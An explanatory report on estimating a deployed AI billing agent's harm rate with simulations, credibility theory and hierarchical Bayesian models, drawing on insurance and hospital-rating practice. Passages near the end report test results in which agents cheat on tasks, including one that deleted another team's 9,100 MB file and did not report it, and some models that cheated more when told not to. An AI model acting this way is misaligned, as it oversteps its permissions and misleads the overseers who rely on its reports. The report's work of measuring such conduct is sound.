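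A deployer's own records may provide better test material. The billing company could take a random sample of last year's requests, restore a copy of each account as it stood at the time, and have the agent handle the requests with simulated payment tools. Staff would then grade the agent's actions. The sample has to include routine requests as well as memorable ones, or it will be as unrepresentative of ordinary use as a set of difficult prompts.

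Another option is a shadow-mode trial, in which the agent receives live requests and proposes actions that nobody carries out. Staff do the work as usual, and the company compares their actions with the agent's proposals. The requests and account data are real and current, which removes much of the guesswork involved in a simulation. However, the company has to pay people to do every task and to grade the proposals. When the agent and a staff member disagree, the staff member may also be the one who is wrong.

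The main weakness of shadow mode is that the agent never sees the results of its own actions. If it proposes closing an account and the clerk issues a refund instead, the account no longer matches the agent's plan, and its next proposal is poor evidence of what it would have done if deployed. Shadow mode therefore works well for a single refund but badly for a task with twenty dependent steps.

Shadow trials also need to include enough tasks to give a useful estimate. If a trial of 2,000 tasks produces three harmful proposals, the estimated rate is 1.5 per 1,000 tasks, but the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 4.4.

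The billing agent's first month was close to a shadow trial because a person had to approve every action. The six rejected actions give the same estimate of 1.5 harmful proposals per 1,000 tasks, from twice as many tasks. Unlike in a shadow trial, however, the approvers saw each proposal before forming their own view, so they may have approved mistakes that a clerk working independently would have exposed.

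### Turning the forecast into a prior

Simulations and shadow trials measure how often the agent attempts something harmful. If reviewers or other safeguards will check its actions, the company must multiply that rate by the share of harmful attempts that get past them, as in Bouke's formula. The company must also convert any rate per response into a rate per task.

A simulation may also find no harmful actions at all. A forecast of exactly zero would be useless as a prior, because no later evidence could raise it. Williams and colleagues avoid zeros by estimating the rate from K harmful responses among N as

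(K + 1/2) / (N + 1)

This is the same as adding half a harmful response and half a harmless one to the data. In Bayesian terms, it is the mean of the posterior under the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting distribution. For no harmful actions in 4,000 tasks, it gives 0.125 per 1,000, close to the 0.1 from the formula of Quigley and colleagues. For six harmful actions, it gives 1.62 instead of 1.5, so the correction matters less as the count grows. With a count of zero, the estimate depends only on the sample size. A simulation of 1,000 tasks would give 0.5 per 1,000, and one of 100,000 tasks would give 0.005.

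The forecast also needs a margin of error. Suppose the company believes there is a 95% chance that the true rate is within a factor of five of the forecast f, so between f/5 and 5f. If the error follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is

σ = ln 5 / 1.96 ≈ 0.82

The rate itself then has a lognormal distribution with median f and mean f × e^(σ²/2), or about 1.4f. The mean is higher than the forecast because a rate five times above the forecast raises the mean more than a rate five times below it lowers the mean. The variance divided by the square of the mean is e^(σ²) − 1, or about 0.96.

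The gamma distribution is a more convenient form for the prior because it combines easily with incident counts, as a later section explains. Its shape parameter equals the square of the mean divided by the variance, which here is 1/0.96, or about 1. The shape works like a count of incidents already seen, so this forecast carries roughly as much information as one observed incident.

| Forecast trusted at 95% within a factor of | Shape of the gamma prior | Mean of the prior |
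|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 1.06f |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.17f |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.4f |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.0f |

The match is approximate. A gamma prior with a shape of 1 and a mean of 1.4f has a 95% range of f/28 to 5.2f. The upper limit is close to the company's 5f, but the lower limit is far below its f/5. The gamma distribution whose 95% range is exactly f/5 to 5f has a shape of nearly 2. With either prior, the forecast carries as much weight as one or two incidents.

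Suppose the billing company had replayed old requests before launch, forecast 1 harmful action per 1,000 tasks, and trusted that forecast to within a factor of five. The resulting prior has a mean of 1.4 per 1,000 and counts as much as observing one harmful action in about 700 tasks, which is about five days of the agent's work. Adding the first month's six harmful actions in 4,000 tasks gives seven in 4,700, or 1.5 per 1,000, almost the same as the rate without the forecast.

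For a harm a hundred times rarer, a forecast with the same margin of error would be as informative as data from 70,000 tasks, or about a year and a half of work. A simulation is therefore most useful for harms too rare to show up in the first few months. They must still be common enough to appear in the simulation. OpenAI puts the limit for its own experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and the loss of a database is rarer than that.

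A fivefold margin of error is about right for OpenAI's 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, 19 of which were well within it. But the other was wrong by a factor of 21, even though OpenAI was forecasting its own model's behaviour from its own recent traffic. A company that has never checked a forecast against real use should start with a margin of tenfold or more, and narrow it only when its own comparisons justify that.

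## Weighting the deployment's own record against the population average

The billing company now has to combine its agent's clean month with the average of 0.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks from the ten comparable deployments. Insurers have dealt with this kind of problem for more than a century. A factory with few accidents wants to pay less than other factories in its trade, and the insurer has to judge how much of the good record was luck. The insurers' answer, called credibility theory, is a weighted average:

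estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × population average

The credibility factor Z is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to the deployment's own record. The billing agent's own rate is zero, so its estimate is 0.5 × (1 − Z). Actuaries have two main rules for choosing Z. For this agent, the older rule gives 0.04 and the newer one gives 0.67, which lead to estimates of 0.48 and 0.17 per 1,000 tasks.

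### Origins in workers' compensation

Credibility theory began in the United States in the 1910s, when insurers had to set rates for workers' compensation, a new compulsory cover for injuries at work. Whitney (1918), in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, used a machine shop to describe the problem. An insurer that knows only that a business is a machine shop should charge it the average rate for machine shops. But the shop also has its own accident record, which may be a better guide than the average if the shop is large.

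Whitney saw that the right weight depends on how much the true rates vary within the class, as well as on the size of the shop. If all machine shops were equally dangerous, any difference between their records would be luck, and the insurer should ignore it. But if some shops are much more dangerous than others, an unusual record probably reflects a real difference. Whitney thought measuring that variation for every class of business was impractical, so his formula contained a constant that insurers had to set by judgement.

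The approach was unusual for its time because statistics textbooks assumed that an analyst knew nothing beyond the data. In *An Introduction to Credibility Theory*, Longley-Cook (1962) quotes the actuary Arthur Bailey, who called his profession's practice an "organized revolt against discarding all prior knowledge".

### The older rule: when a record can stand alone

Mowbray (1914), in *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium?*, asked how many workers an insurer must observe before it can rely on their accident rate alone. He required a high probability that the observed rate would be close to the true one. Actuaries now call this approach limited fluctuation credibility. A common version requires a 90% chance that the number of claims falls within 5% of its expected value.

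The required number of claims follows from the Poisson distribution. A count with an expected value of N has a standard deviation of √N. If N is large, the count has a 90% chance of falling within 1.645 standard deviations of N. The test therefore requires 1.645 × √N to be no more than 0.05 × N, which gives

N ≥ (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

A record with at least 1,082 expected claims gets full credibility, so Z = 1 and the population average gets no weight. At 0.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks, the billing agent would need about 2.2 million tasks to reach this standard, which would take 45 years at its present pace.

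A shorter record gets partial credibility:

Z = √(N / 1,082)

The square root keeps the estimate equally steady for records of any length. With a quarter of the required claims, a record's rate fluctuates twice as much as it would with the full number, so the rule halves its weight. For the billing agent, the population average gives an N of 2, so Z is √(2/1,082), or 0.04.

Actuaries seldom know the expected number of claims, so they usually compare the observed number with the standard, according to the textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, first written by Gary Dean. For a record without incidents, that would make Z zero. An agent could complete a million tasks without harming anyone and still get the population average as its estimate, so this version of the rule is useless for clean records.

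The thresholds of 5% and 90% are also arbitrary, as Longley-Cook acknowledges. He lists alternatives that require from 271 to 10,623 claims. The billing agent would get a Z of 0.09 under the most lenient and 0.01 under the strictest, so its clean month would count for very little either way.

Estimating the rates of rarer harms takes far more exposure. Using a looser margin of 10%, Mowbray calculated that an insurer would have to observe 4,605 workers for a year to get a dependable rate of temporary disability, and 448,264 to get one for fatal accidents, which were about 90 times rarer.

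### The newer rule: which mix has the smallest error

At a meeting of actuaries in Lucerne in 1965, the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann presented a different way of choosing Z. He published the derivation in 1967 in *Experience Rating and Credibility*. He chose the Z that minimizes the expected squared error between the weighted average and the true rate.

Each of the two figures can be wrong for its own reason. The deployment's own rate can be wrong because of luck. If v is the average within-deployment variance for one unit of exposure, the own rate over n units has a variance of v/n. The population average can be wrong because this deployment may be better or worse than average. The typical size of that error is the between-deployment variance, τ², which measures how much true harm rates differ from one deployment to another. With a weight of Z on the own rate, the expected squared error of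 the mixture is

Z² × v/n + (1 − Z)² × τ²

There is no third term, because luck during the month has nothing to do with whether the deployment is better or worse than average. As Z rises, the first term grows and the second shrinks. The sum is smallest where a small change in Z makes no difference to it, which happens when Z × v/n = (1 − Z) × τ². Solving for Z gives

Z = n / (n + K), where K = v / τ²

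K is the amount of exposure at which the deployment's own record and the population average get equal weight. K is large when v is large, because luck then affects the record strongly, and small when τ² is large, because the average is then a poor guide to any one deployment. The larger K is, the more slowly the record's weight, Z, increases with exposure. Z approaches 1 as the record grows but never reaches it.

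*Topics in Credibility Theory* (Dean, 2005) derives the same formula more intuitively. When an analyst combines two uncertain figures, a sensible weight for each is one divided by its variance, so the less certain figure counts for less. The weights 1/(v/n) and 1/τ², scaled to add up to one, are Z and 1 − Z.

Whitney's 1918 formula had the same form, but he assumed that true rates within a class follow a normal distribution. Bühlmann's formula needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution. It requires the two variances, and he noted that nobody had yet worked on estimating them from data.

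### Calculating Z for the billing agent

The ten comparable deployments provide both variances. Their incident counts, each over 4,000 tasks, were 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5 and 7. One unit of exposure is 1,000 tasks, so n is 4 for every deployment, including the company's own.

1. The counts have a mean of 2 and a variance of 6.
2. If all ten deployments had the same true rate, luck alone would produce a variance of about 2, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. The remaining 4 is the part that luck doesn't explain.
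3. Dividing a count by 4 turns it into a rate per 1,000 tasks, which divides its variance by 16. The between-deployment variance τ² is therefore 4/16, or 0.25, and the standard deviation of the true rates is 0.5 per 1,000.
4. The average deployment has 0.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks, so the within-deployment variance v for one unit of exposure is also 0.5.
5. K is 0.5/0.25 = 2, which means 2,000 tasks.
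6. Z is 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67.

The estimate after the clean month is therefore 0.67 × 0 + 0.33 × 0.5, or 0.167 per 1,000 tasks. At that rate the company should expect two incidents every three months, at an average cost of $133 a month, compared with $400 at the population average.

A quicker way to get the same result is to add the incidents and tasks directly. Multiplying K by the population average gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the formula counts the ten deployments as one incident in 2,000 tasks and adds that to the company's own record. The total is one incident in 6,000 tasks, or 0.167 per 1,000. If the month had included one incident, the total would be two in 6,000, or 0.333 per 1,000.

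| Incidents in the month | Own rate per 1,000 | Limited fluctuation estimate (Z = 0.04) | Bühlmann estimate (Z = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 1.0 |

The older rule looks more cautious after a month without incidents, but it also responds very slowly when they occur. Five incidents in a month would raise its estimate by only 0.05.

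### Why the rules disagree so widely

Limited fluctuation credibility falls back on the population average when a deployment's record is too unstable to use alone, regardless of how well that average describes individual deployments. Z would still be 0.04 if each of the ten deployments had had two incidents, or if one of them had had all twenty. Bühlmann's rule aims for the mixture closest to the deployment's true rate, so it weighs how noisy the record is against how poorly the average describes individual deployments.

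Insurers have good reasons to want stable premiums. Longley-Cook points out that premiums that jump from year to year make customers and regulators doubt the method, and lead people to cancel their policies and take out new ones. The billing company sets no premiums and wants the most accurate estimate it can get. It can put the variances from the ten deployments into the formula for expected squared error to calculate how much accuracy it would lose with each choice of Z. The square root of the expected squared error is a typical error in the estimated rate.

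| Method | Z | Typical error per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Population average alone | 0 | 0.50 |
| Limited fluctuation | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Bühlmann | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Own record alone | 1 | 0.35 |

For deployments this varied, even using one month's record alone would do better on average than the older rule. A Z of 0.04 would be best if the true rates had a standard deviation of only 0.075 per 1,000, or 15% of their mean. The ten counts are far too scattered for that to be plausible. If all ten deployments had the same true rate, chance would produce counts this scattered less than 1% of the time.

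The two rules give different weights because of how much the ten deployments vary, not because the older rule uses a square root. Longley-Cook compared the square root with a curve of the newer form, n/(n + K), scaled to reach 1 at the same point. With a full credibility standard of 1,000 claims, the square root gives a record of 500 claims a weight of 0.71, and the curve gives it 0.75. But his curve has a K of 500 claims, while the billing agent's K, which depends on that variation, is equivalent to a single expected incident.

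The older rule also treats the population average as exact. Baron, Ye and Chattopadhyay (2021), in *Limited-Fluctuation Credibility under Uncertain Priors*, allow for error in the average. One of their methods limits the fluctuation from both sources, which can leave no acceptable value of Z. Their example is an insurer covering a completely new type of event, with little or no past experience.

The billing company is in this position. Its population average comes from ten deployments and has a standard error of about 0.19 per 1,000. With a margin of 5% and a probability of 90% for both sources, Z would have to be below 0.05 to limit the fluctuation from the company's own record, and above 0.9 to limit the fluctuation from the average. No weight meets both limits, because both figures are too imprecise. Bühlmann's rule still gives an answer because it selects the best available mixture, even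 when that mixture is poor.

The company could also test the two rules against each other. Bühlmann doubted that minimising squared error was enough to justify an estimate, and passed on another argument from his colleague Paul Thyrion, that customers with the same record should, as a group, pay what they cost the insurer. Four of the ten deployments had a month with no incidents. If 0.167 is the right estimate after such a month, those four should have about 2.7 incidents between them over their next 4,000 tasks each. The older rule predicts 7.7. One more month of counts from the four operators would show which prediction is closer.

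### Deployments of different sizes

The ten deployments did the same number of tasks, which real ones seldom do. Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published a version for unequal exposures in 1970. *On the Estimation of the Credibility Factor* credits this version with the standard estimators of the two variances. It assumes that the variance of a deployment's observed rate is inversely proportional to its exposure, so doubling the number of tasks halves the variance. The formula for Z stays the same, with n as the deployment's total exposure. All deployments in the population share one K, but each has its own Z.

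| Tasks completed | Z | Estimate per 1,000 if there were no incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 | 0.67 | 0.167 |
| 20,000 | 0.91 | 0.045 |
| 48,000 (one year) | 0.96 | 0.02 |

Unequal exposures also change the calculation of τ², because a rate from a small deployment is more likely to be extreme by luck. Suppose there are d deployments, with exposures n₁, n₂ and so on, rates r₁, r₂ and so on, a total exposure of N and a pooled rate of r. Then

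τ² = [Σ nᵢ(rᵢ − r)² − (d − 1)v] / [N − Σ nᵢ² / N]

The first sum measures how far the deployments' rates are from the pooled rate, and gives more weight to larger deployments. The formula then subtracts the part expected from chance. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, v equals the pooled rate r. For the ten equal deployments, the formula gives (13.5 − 4.5)/(40 − 4), which is 0.25 as before.

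Suppose the deployment with seven incidents had done 14,000 tasks instead of 4,000. Its rate would be 0.5 per 1,000, which is unremarkable. The pooled rate would fall to 0.4 and τ² to 0.073, while K would rise to 5.5. The billing agent's Z would be 0.42 and its estimate 0.23. A company that compared raw incident counts without accounting for the number of tasks would mistake a busy deployment for a dangerous one, and so give its own clean month too much weight.

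### The spread matters as much as the average

The estimate depends on the spread of the true rates as well as their average, but people who look for an outside rate usually ask only for the average. In the next table, the population average stays at 0.5 per 1,000 and only the standard deviation of the true rates changes.

| Standard deviation between deployments, per 1,000 | K, in thousands of tasks | Z | Estimate after a clean month |
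|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.167 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.056 |

The same clean month leads to estimates that differ by a factor of six, and the more varied population produces the lower one. If the average stays the same while the spread grows, a few deployments must be very bad and many very good, so an agent with a clean month is probably one of the good ones.

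Ten deployments are few for estimating a variance, and a single one can change the result considerably. Leaving out the worst deployment, which had seven incidents, raises K from 2 to about 3.2 and lowers Z from 0.67 to 0.56. The estimate after a clean month hardly changes, at 0.159, because the population average also falls, but the estimate after a month with five incidents falls from 1.0 to 0.86. The company can repeat this check for each deployment. Leaving out one of the clean deployments raises the clean-month estimate to 0.20, and leaving out the one with five incidents lowers it to 0.13.

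A wrong assumption about luck can distort the estimate more than an unusual deployment can. The calculation assumed that incident counts within a deployment follow a Poisson distribution, so their variance equals their mean. If incidents instead come in clusters that make this variance twice the mean, luck explains 4 of the total variance of 6, leaving 2 for real differences between deployments. K then rises to 8, Z falls to 0.33, and the estimate after a month with no incidents doubles to 0.333.

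The company could check this with monthly counts from each deployment. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives a version of the method that estimates v from the variation between periods within each deployment, without assuming a Poisson distribution. The company should therefore ask the operators for several months of counts, with the number of tasks in each month.

The estimate of τ² can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. This would happen if the ten counts had all been between 1 and 3, with the same mean of 2, because their variance would be smaller than chance alone would normally produce. According to the textbook chapter, the method doesn't work in such a case. Setting τ² and Z to zero would assume that all deployments are alike, which ten small counts can't prove. It would be more sensible to assume a modest spread and try several values, as in the table above.

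These difficulties also weaken the claim that Bühlmann's rule gives the smallest error. Dean notes that this is guaranteed only if K is calculated from the true variances. In practice, K has to be estimated, so the weights are not strictly optimal. A hierarchical model, which estimates each deployment's rate and the spread between deployments together, can take the uncertainty about K into account.

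### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a deployment's true rate stays constant. Dean warns that this assumption is easily violated, for example when a young driver gains experience. An agent's rate can also change suddenly if its provider updates the model.

The weighting also can't help estimate the risk of losing the billing database. None of the ten deployments has lost one, so the population average and both variances would be zero, and K would be zero divided by zero. Early actuaries knew their methods had this limit. Mowbray warned that his test was unsuitable for coal mining and blasting, where the danger of a catastrophe is high. Whitney reported that insurers left the largest part of catastrophic losses out of a firm's record.

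For ordinary incidents, squared error treats overestimates and underestimates of harm alike. If the estimate is 0.167, a true rate of 0.267 and a true rate of 0.067 count as equally large mistakes. But the first means more double charges than the company planned for, while the second means it pays people to check work that needs less checking. It is clearer to keep the estimate neutral and weigh these consequences when choosing the autonomy level, because if the company raised the estimate to be safe, people who used it later would not know by how much.

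Finally, the formula gives a single number without an interval. An agent with one incident in 10,000 tasks would have the same estimate as the billing agent, because adding one incident in 2,000 tasks gives two in 12,000, or 0.167 per 1,000. Its record is two and a half times as long, so a true rate of 0.5 per 1,000 is less likely for it than for the billing agent. To see this difference, the company needs the whole probability distribution for each agent's harm rate.

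## Modelling many deployments together

A hierarchical model gives the billing company a posterior, the probability distribution for its agent's harm rate given the track record. The company can use the posterior to calculate an upper bound on the harm rate and the chance of an incident next month, as well as a single estimate like Bühlmann's.

### The gamma-Poisson model

The model has three layers:

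1. **Incidents.** Deployment i has a true harm rate λᵢ. Its incident count over nᵢ thousand tasks follows a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢnᵢ.
2. **Rates.** The true rates of comparable deployments follow a gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), with mean a/b and variance a/b².
3. **Population.** Nobody knows a and b exactly, so they have priors of their own.

The lower two layers are easy to work with if a and b are fixed. The gamma density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and the Poisson probability of y incidents in n thousand tasks is proportional to λ^y × e^(−nλ). Bayes' rule multiplies them:

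λ^(a+y−1) × e^(−(b+n)λ)

To update the Gamma(a, b) prior, the company adds its number of incidents, y, to a and its number of tasks in thousands, n, to b. The result is another gamma distribution, Gamma(a + y, b + n). Nuclear safety analysts use the same method to combine industry-wide failure data with one plant's record.

The mean of the posterior is

(a + y)/(b + n) = [n/(n + b)] × (y/n) + [b/(n + b)] × (a/b)

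The right-hand side is Bühlmann's weighted average with K equal to b, so the two methods give exactly the same estimate when a and b are fixed.

The ten comparable deployments have an average rate of 0.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks and a between-deployment variance of 0.25. Matching these to the gamma distribution's mean, a/b, and variance, a/b², gives a = 1 and b = 2, so the population prior is Gamma(1, 2). The billing agent completed 4,000 tasks in a month without incidents, which updates the prior to Gamma(1, 6), with a mean of 1/6, or 0.167 incidents per 1,000 tasks.

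The company should check that a gamma distribution describes the ten deployments reasonably well. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026) recommend simulating new datasets from the fitted model and comparing them with the real one. Under Gamma(1, 2), about 3.3 of ten deployments should have no incidents in 4,000 tasks, and 0.6 should have seven or more. The real numbers were four and one. If all ten had the same true rate, the expected numbers would be 1.4 and 0.05. The gamma model passes this test, but the test is weak because the same ten counts were used to estimate a and b.

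### What the interval adds

The 95% upper bound of Gamma(1, 6) is −ln(0.05)/6, or 0.50 per 1,000 tasks. The rule of three gave 0.75 per 1,000 for the same incident-free month. The new bound is lower because the prior counts as 2,000 extra tasks, and 3/6,000 is 0.50 per 1,000.

The previous section ended with two agents that have the same estimate but records of different lengths. Their posteriors show the difference.

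| | No incidents in 4,000 tasks | One incident in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Gamma(1, 6) | Gamma(2, 12) |
| Mean per 1,000 tasks | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 95% upper bound | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Chance that the true rate is above 0.5 | 5% | 1.7% |
| Chance of at least one incident in the next 4,000 tasks | 40% | 44% |

The agent with the longer record is less likely to have a high incident rate, but slightly more likely to have an incident next month, because its past incident makes a rate very close to zero less plausible.

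The last row of the table is a posterior prediction, which averages over all the rates the agent might have. If the current distribution for the rate is Gamma(a, b), the chance of y incidents in the next n thousand tasks is

P(y) = [Γ(a + y) / (Γ(a) × y!)] × [b/(b + n)]^a × [n/(b + n)]^y

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For the billing agent, the chance of another clean month is 6/(6 + 4), or 60%.

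A company that treated 0.167 as the exact rate would calculate a 49% chance of at least one incident and a 3% chance of three or more, whereas the posterior gives 40% and 6.4%. The true rate is probably below 0.167 but could be several times higher, so months with no incidents and months with three or more are both more likely than the single estimate implies.

A posterior also gives the company the probability that the rate exceeds a limit. Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, recommended this approach to the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Congress had told the agency to penalise any hospital that had more readmissions than expected. A hospital with 11 readmissions instead of an expected 10 got the same penalty as one with 110 instead of an expected 100, although the larger hospital's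 excess is much stronger evidence of a problem. Ash and colleagues proposed basing the penalty on the probability that the hospital's true ratio of actual to expected readmissions exceeds 1.

### Estimating the population from ten deployments

The calculation so far uses empirical Bayes, which estimates a and b from the data and then treats them as exact. The answer can depend on how they are estimated. Maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed counts most probable, gives roughly Gamma(0.76, 1.52) for the ten deployments and lowers the billing agent's estimate from 0.167 to 0.14.

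Treating a and b as exact hardly matters when the population is large. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) studied heart attack deaths at 4,289 US hospitals. Their hospital estimates from a model with priors on the population's mean and variance had a correlation of 0.9994 with those from a standard likelihood fit. Ten deployments provide much less information about their population, and fixing a and b ignores the resulting uncertainty.

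A full Bayesian model includes uncertainty about the population of deployments. The company can work through a small version in a spreadsheet. Suppose that before looking at the counts it considers nine populations equally likely, one for each combination of an average rate of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 per 1,000 tasks and a gamma shape of 4, 1 or 0.25. The standard deviation of the true rates is half the average with a shape of 4, equal to the average with a shape of 1, and twice the average with a shape of 0.25.

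For each population, the company uses the formula for P(y) to calculate how probable the ten observed counts are. It then scales the nine results to add up to 1, which gives each population's weight. Gamma(1, 2) has the largest weight, 42%, and the other eight share the remaining 58%.

| | Gamma(1, 2) treated as exact | Nine populations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, before the first month, of a true rate above 2 per 1,000 | 1.8% | 4.6% |
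| Estimate after a clean month | 0.167 | 0.12 |
| 95% upper bound after a clean month | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Chance of an incident in the next 4,000 tasks | 40% | 30% |
| Estimate after a month with five incidents | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Treating the prior as exact makes a very bad new deployment look less than half as likely as it should. After a clean month, however, the full model gives the lower estimate, because the month is also evidence about the population. A clean record is more probable if many agents are almost harmless, so it raises the weight on the most varied populations, those with a shape of 0.25, from 31% to 45%.

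The clean-month estimate therefore depends on how much variation the company considered at the start. Excluding the most varied populations raises it from 0.12 to 0.18, and excluding the least varied ones lowers it to 0.11. The ten counts aren't enough to determine how varied the population is. With an average of 0.5, they are about three times as probable under a shape of 1 as under a shape of 0.25, and less than five times as probable as under a shape of 4.

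Among the middle 95% of deployments ranked by harm rate, the worst has about 8 times the rate of the best if the shape is 4, about 150 times if it is 1, and several million times if it is 0.25. Few people would believe that billing agents doing similar work with similar tools differ by a factor of several million, so the company has a good reason to drop the most varied populations and use 0.18.

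Larger models have too many unknowns for a spreadsheet. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a software package that fits hierarchical models to past clinical trials, including trials that count events. The package uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a large random sample from the posterior. For event rates, *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, a guide from the drug company Novartis's research institutes (NIBR), suggests approximating the sample with a weighted mixture of a few gamma distributions. Analysts can update this mixture by hand when each month's count comes in.

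Data from more deployments would make the estimates of a and b more precise, but would not give the prior much more weight. The ten deployments did 40,000 tasks in total, and the prior they produce carries the weight of 2,000. If true rates vary as much as Gamma(1, 2) implies, a prior based on a thousand deployments would carry the same weight, because the new agent's place in the population would still be unknown even if the population were known perfectly.

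### Why a prior for all agents says little

A company with fewer than ten comparable deployments could use a prior for AI agents in general, but recent test results suggest that this prior would have to be wide. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. For each of 20 models, it includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest share (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

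| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate in the test is 78 times the lowest. If 95% of agents had harm rates within a range this wide, the matching gamma prior would have a shape of about 1.2 and carry about as much information as one observed incident. With an average of 0.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks, the prior would count as about 2,400 tasks, and the billing agent's own month would get a little over 60% of the weight. Real harm rates probably vary more than this, because deployed agents also differ in their tasks, tools and instructions, while every model in the test faced the same scenarios. The company would also have to get the average harm rate from a source other than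 test results.

Cheating in a test is not harm. In one case Faisal describes, the tester asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. In a real company that would be an incident, but here the other team was part of the scenario. Cheating rates also depend on what the tester counts as cheating and how well the tester detects it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor may miss some cases.

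A model's cheating rate may still help to predict its harm rate. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that it does. A hierarchical model can test this once both rates have been reported for enough deployments.

### Using what is known about the deployment

Instead of pulling every deployment towards one average, a hierarchical model can pull each towards the average for deployments like it. Gelman and colleagues recommend this for clinical trials, where a treatment's effect depends partly on the patients and the setting. For agents, the second layer of the model becomes

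λᵢ ~ Gamma(a, a/μᵢ), where ln μᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ

The predictor xᵢ is something known about deployment i before anyone counts its incidents, and μᵢ is the average rate for deployments with that value. For a yes-or-no predictor, such as whether the agent can issue refunds, e^β₁ is the ratio between the two groups' average rates. The model can include more predictors in the same way, and the gamma distribution accounts for the variation they don't explain.

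Suppose five of the ten billing deployments could issue refunds and had 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7 incidents, while the five that couldn't had 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3. The average rate is 0.8 incidents per 1,000 tasks for the deployments that could issue refunds and 0.2 for the others. The billing company's agent issues refunds, so 0.8 is the relevant average. Repeating the credibility calculation within that group raises the estimate after a month without incidents from 0.167 to 0.31 per 1,000 tasks.

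The evidence for this difference is weak, however. Randomly dividing the ten deployments into two groups of five would give totals at least as uneven as 16 and 4 about 19% of the time. A full model would put a prior on β₁ that favours modest effects, and its estimate would fall between 0.167 and 0.31. Ten deployments are enough to support one predictor, or perhaps two, and the company should choose them before seeing the counts.

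**Model.** Gray Swan's figures suggest that the developer's name is too coarse a predictor. Google's three models in the table differ by a factor of almost eight, and even the two from the Gemini 4 family differ by more than two. The exact model would be a better predictor, but it is often too new to have a record elsewhere. A hierarchical model can add a layer for model families, so that the estimate for a new version starts near those for related models, with a wide margin of error.

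**Tools.** A company can establish what the agent's tools let it change before launch, with more certainty than anything about the model's behaviour.

The same AI model may behave very differently in another domain or under different instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% under the ordinary instructions and 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more when told not to. A single coefficient for strict instructions would be wrong for those four, so the statistical model would need an interaction term that lets the effect differ between AI models.

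### When shrinkage hides a bad newcomer

Statisticians call the pull towards an average "shrinkage". The main objection is that a new deployment with a short record gets roughly the average estimate, whatever its true harm rate. US hospital statisticians have argued about this for more than fifteen years.

Medicare's Hospital Compare website published death rates for individual hospitals. Some hospitals treated only a few heart attacks a year, so their raw rates were almost meaningless. In an example from Ash and colleagues, a hospital with two heart attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, although its true rate almost certainly lies between 5% and 25%. Medicare therefore used a hierarchical model that pulled the rates of small hospitals strongly towards the national average.

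Small hospitals, however, tend to have worse results. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, examined 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that Medicare's model significantly underestimated deaths at the small ones. George and colleagues later asked whether the average risk that the model reported for small hospitals was "a discovery or an assumption", and concluded that the estimate was mistaken. Together, the small hospitals had enough patients to reveal the error, although each had too few to contradict its own estimate.

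*Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020) measured the error for heart valve replacements, using 115,084 operations at 1,166 hospitals. In the table below, a value of 1 means as many deaths as expected for patients of that kind.

| Operations at the hospital | Actual deaths relative to expected | Median estimate from the standard model |
|---|---|---|
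| Fewer than 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 |
| 25 to 49 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| 50 to 124 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Patients at the smallest hospitals died almost twice as often as expected, but a typical hospital of that size appeared average under the standard model.

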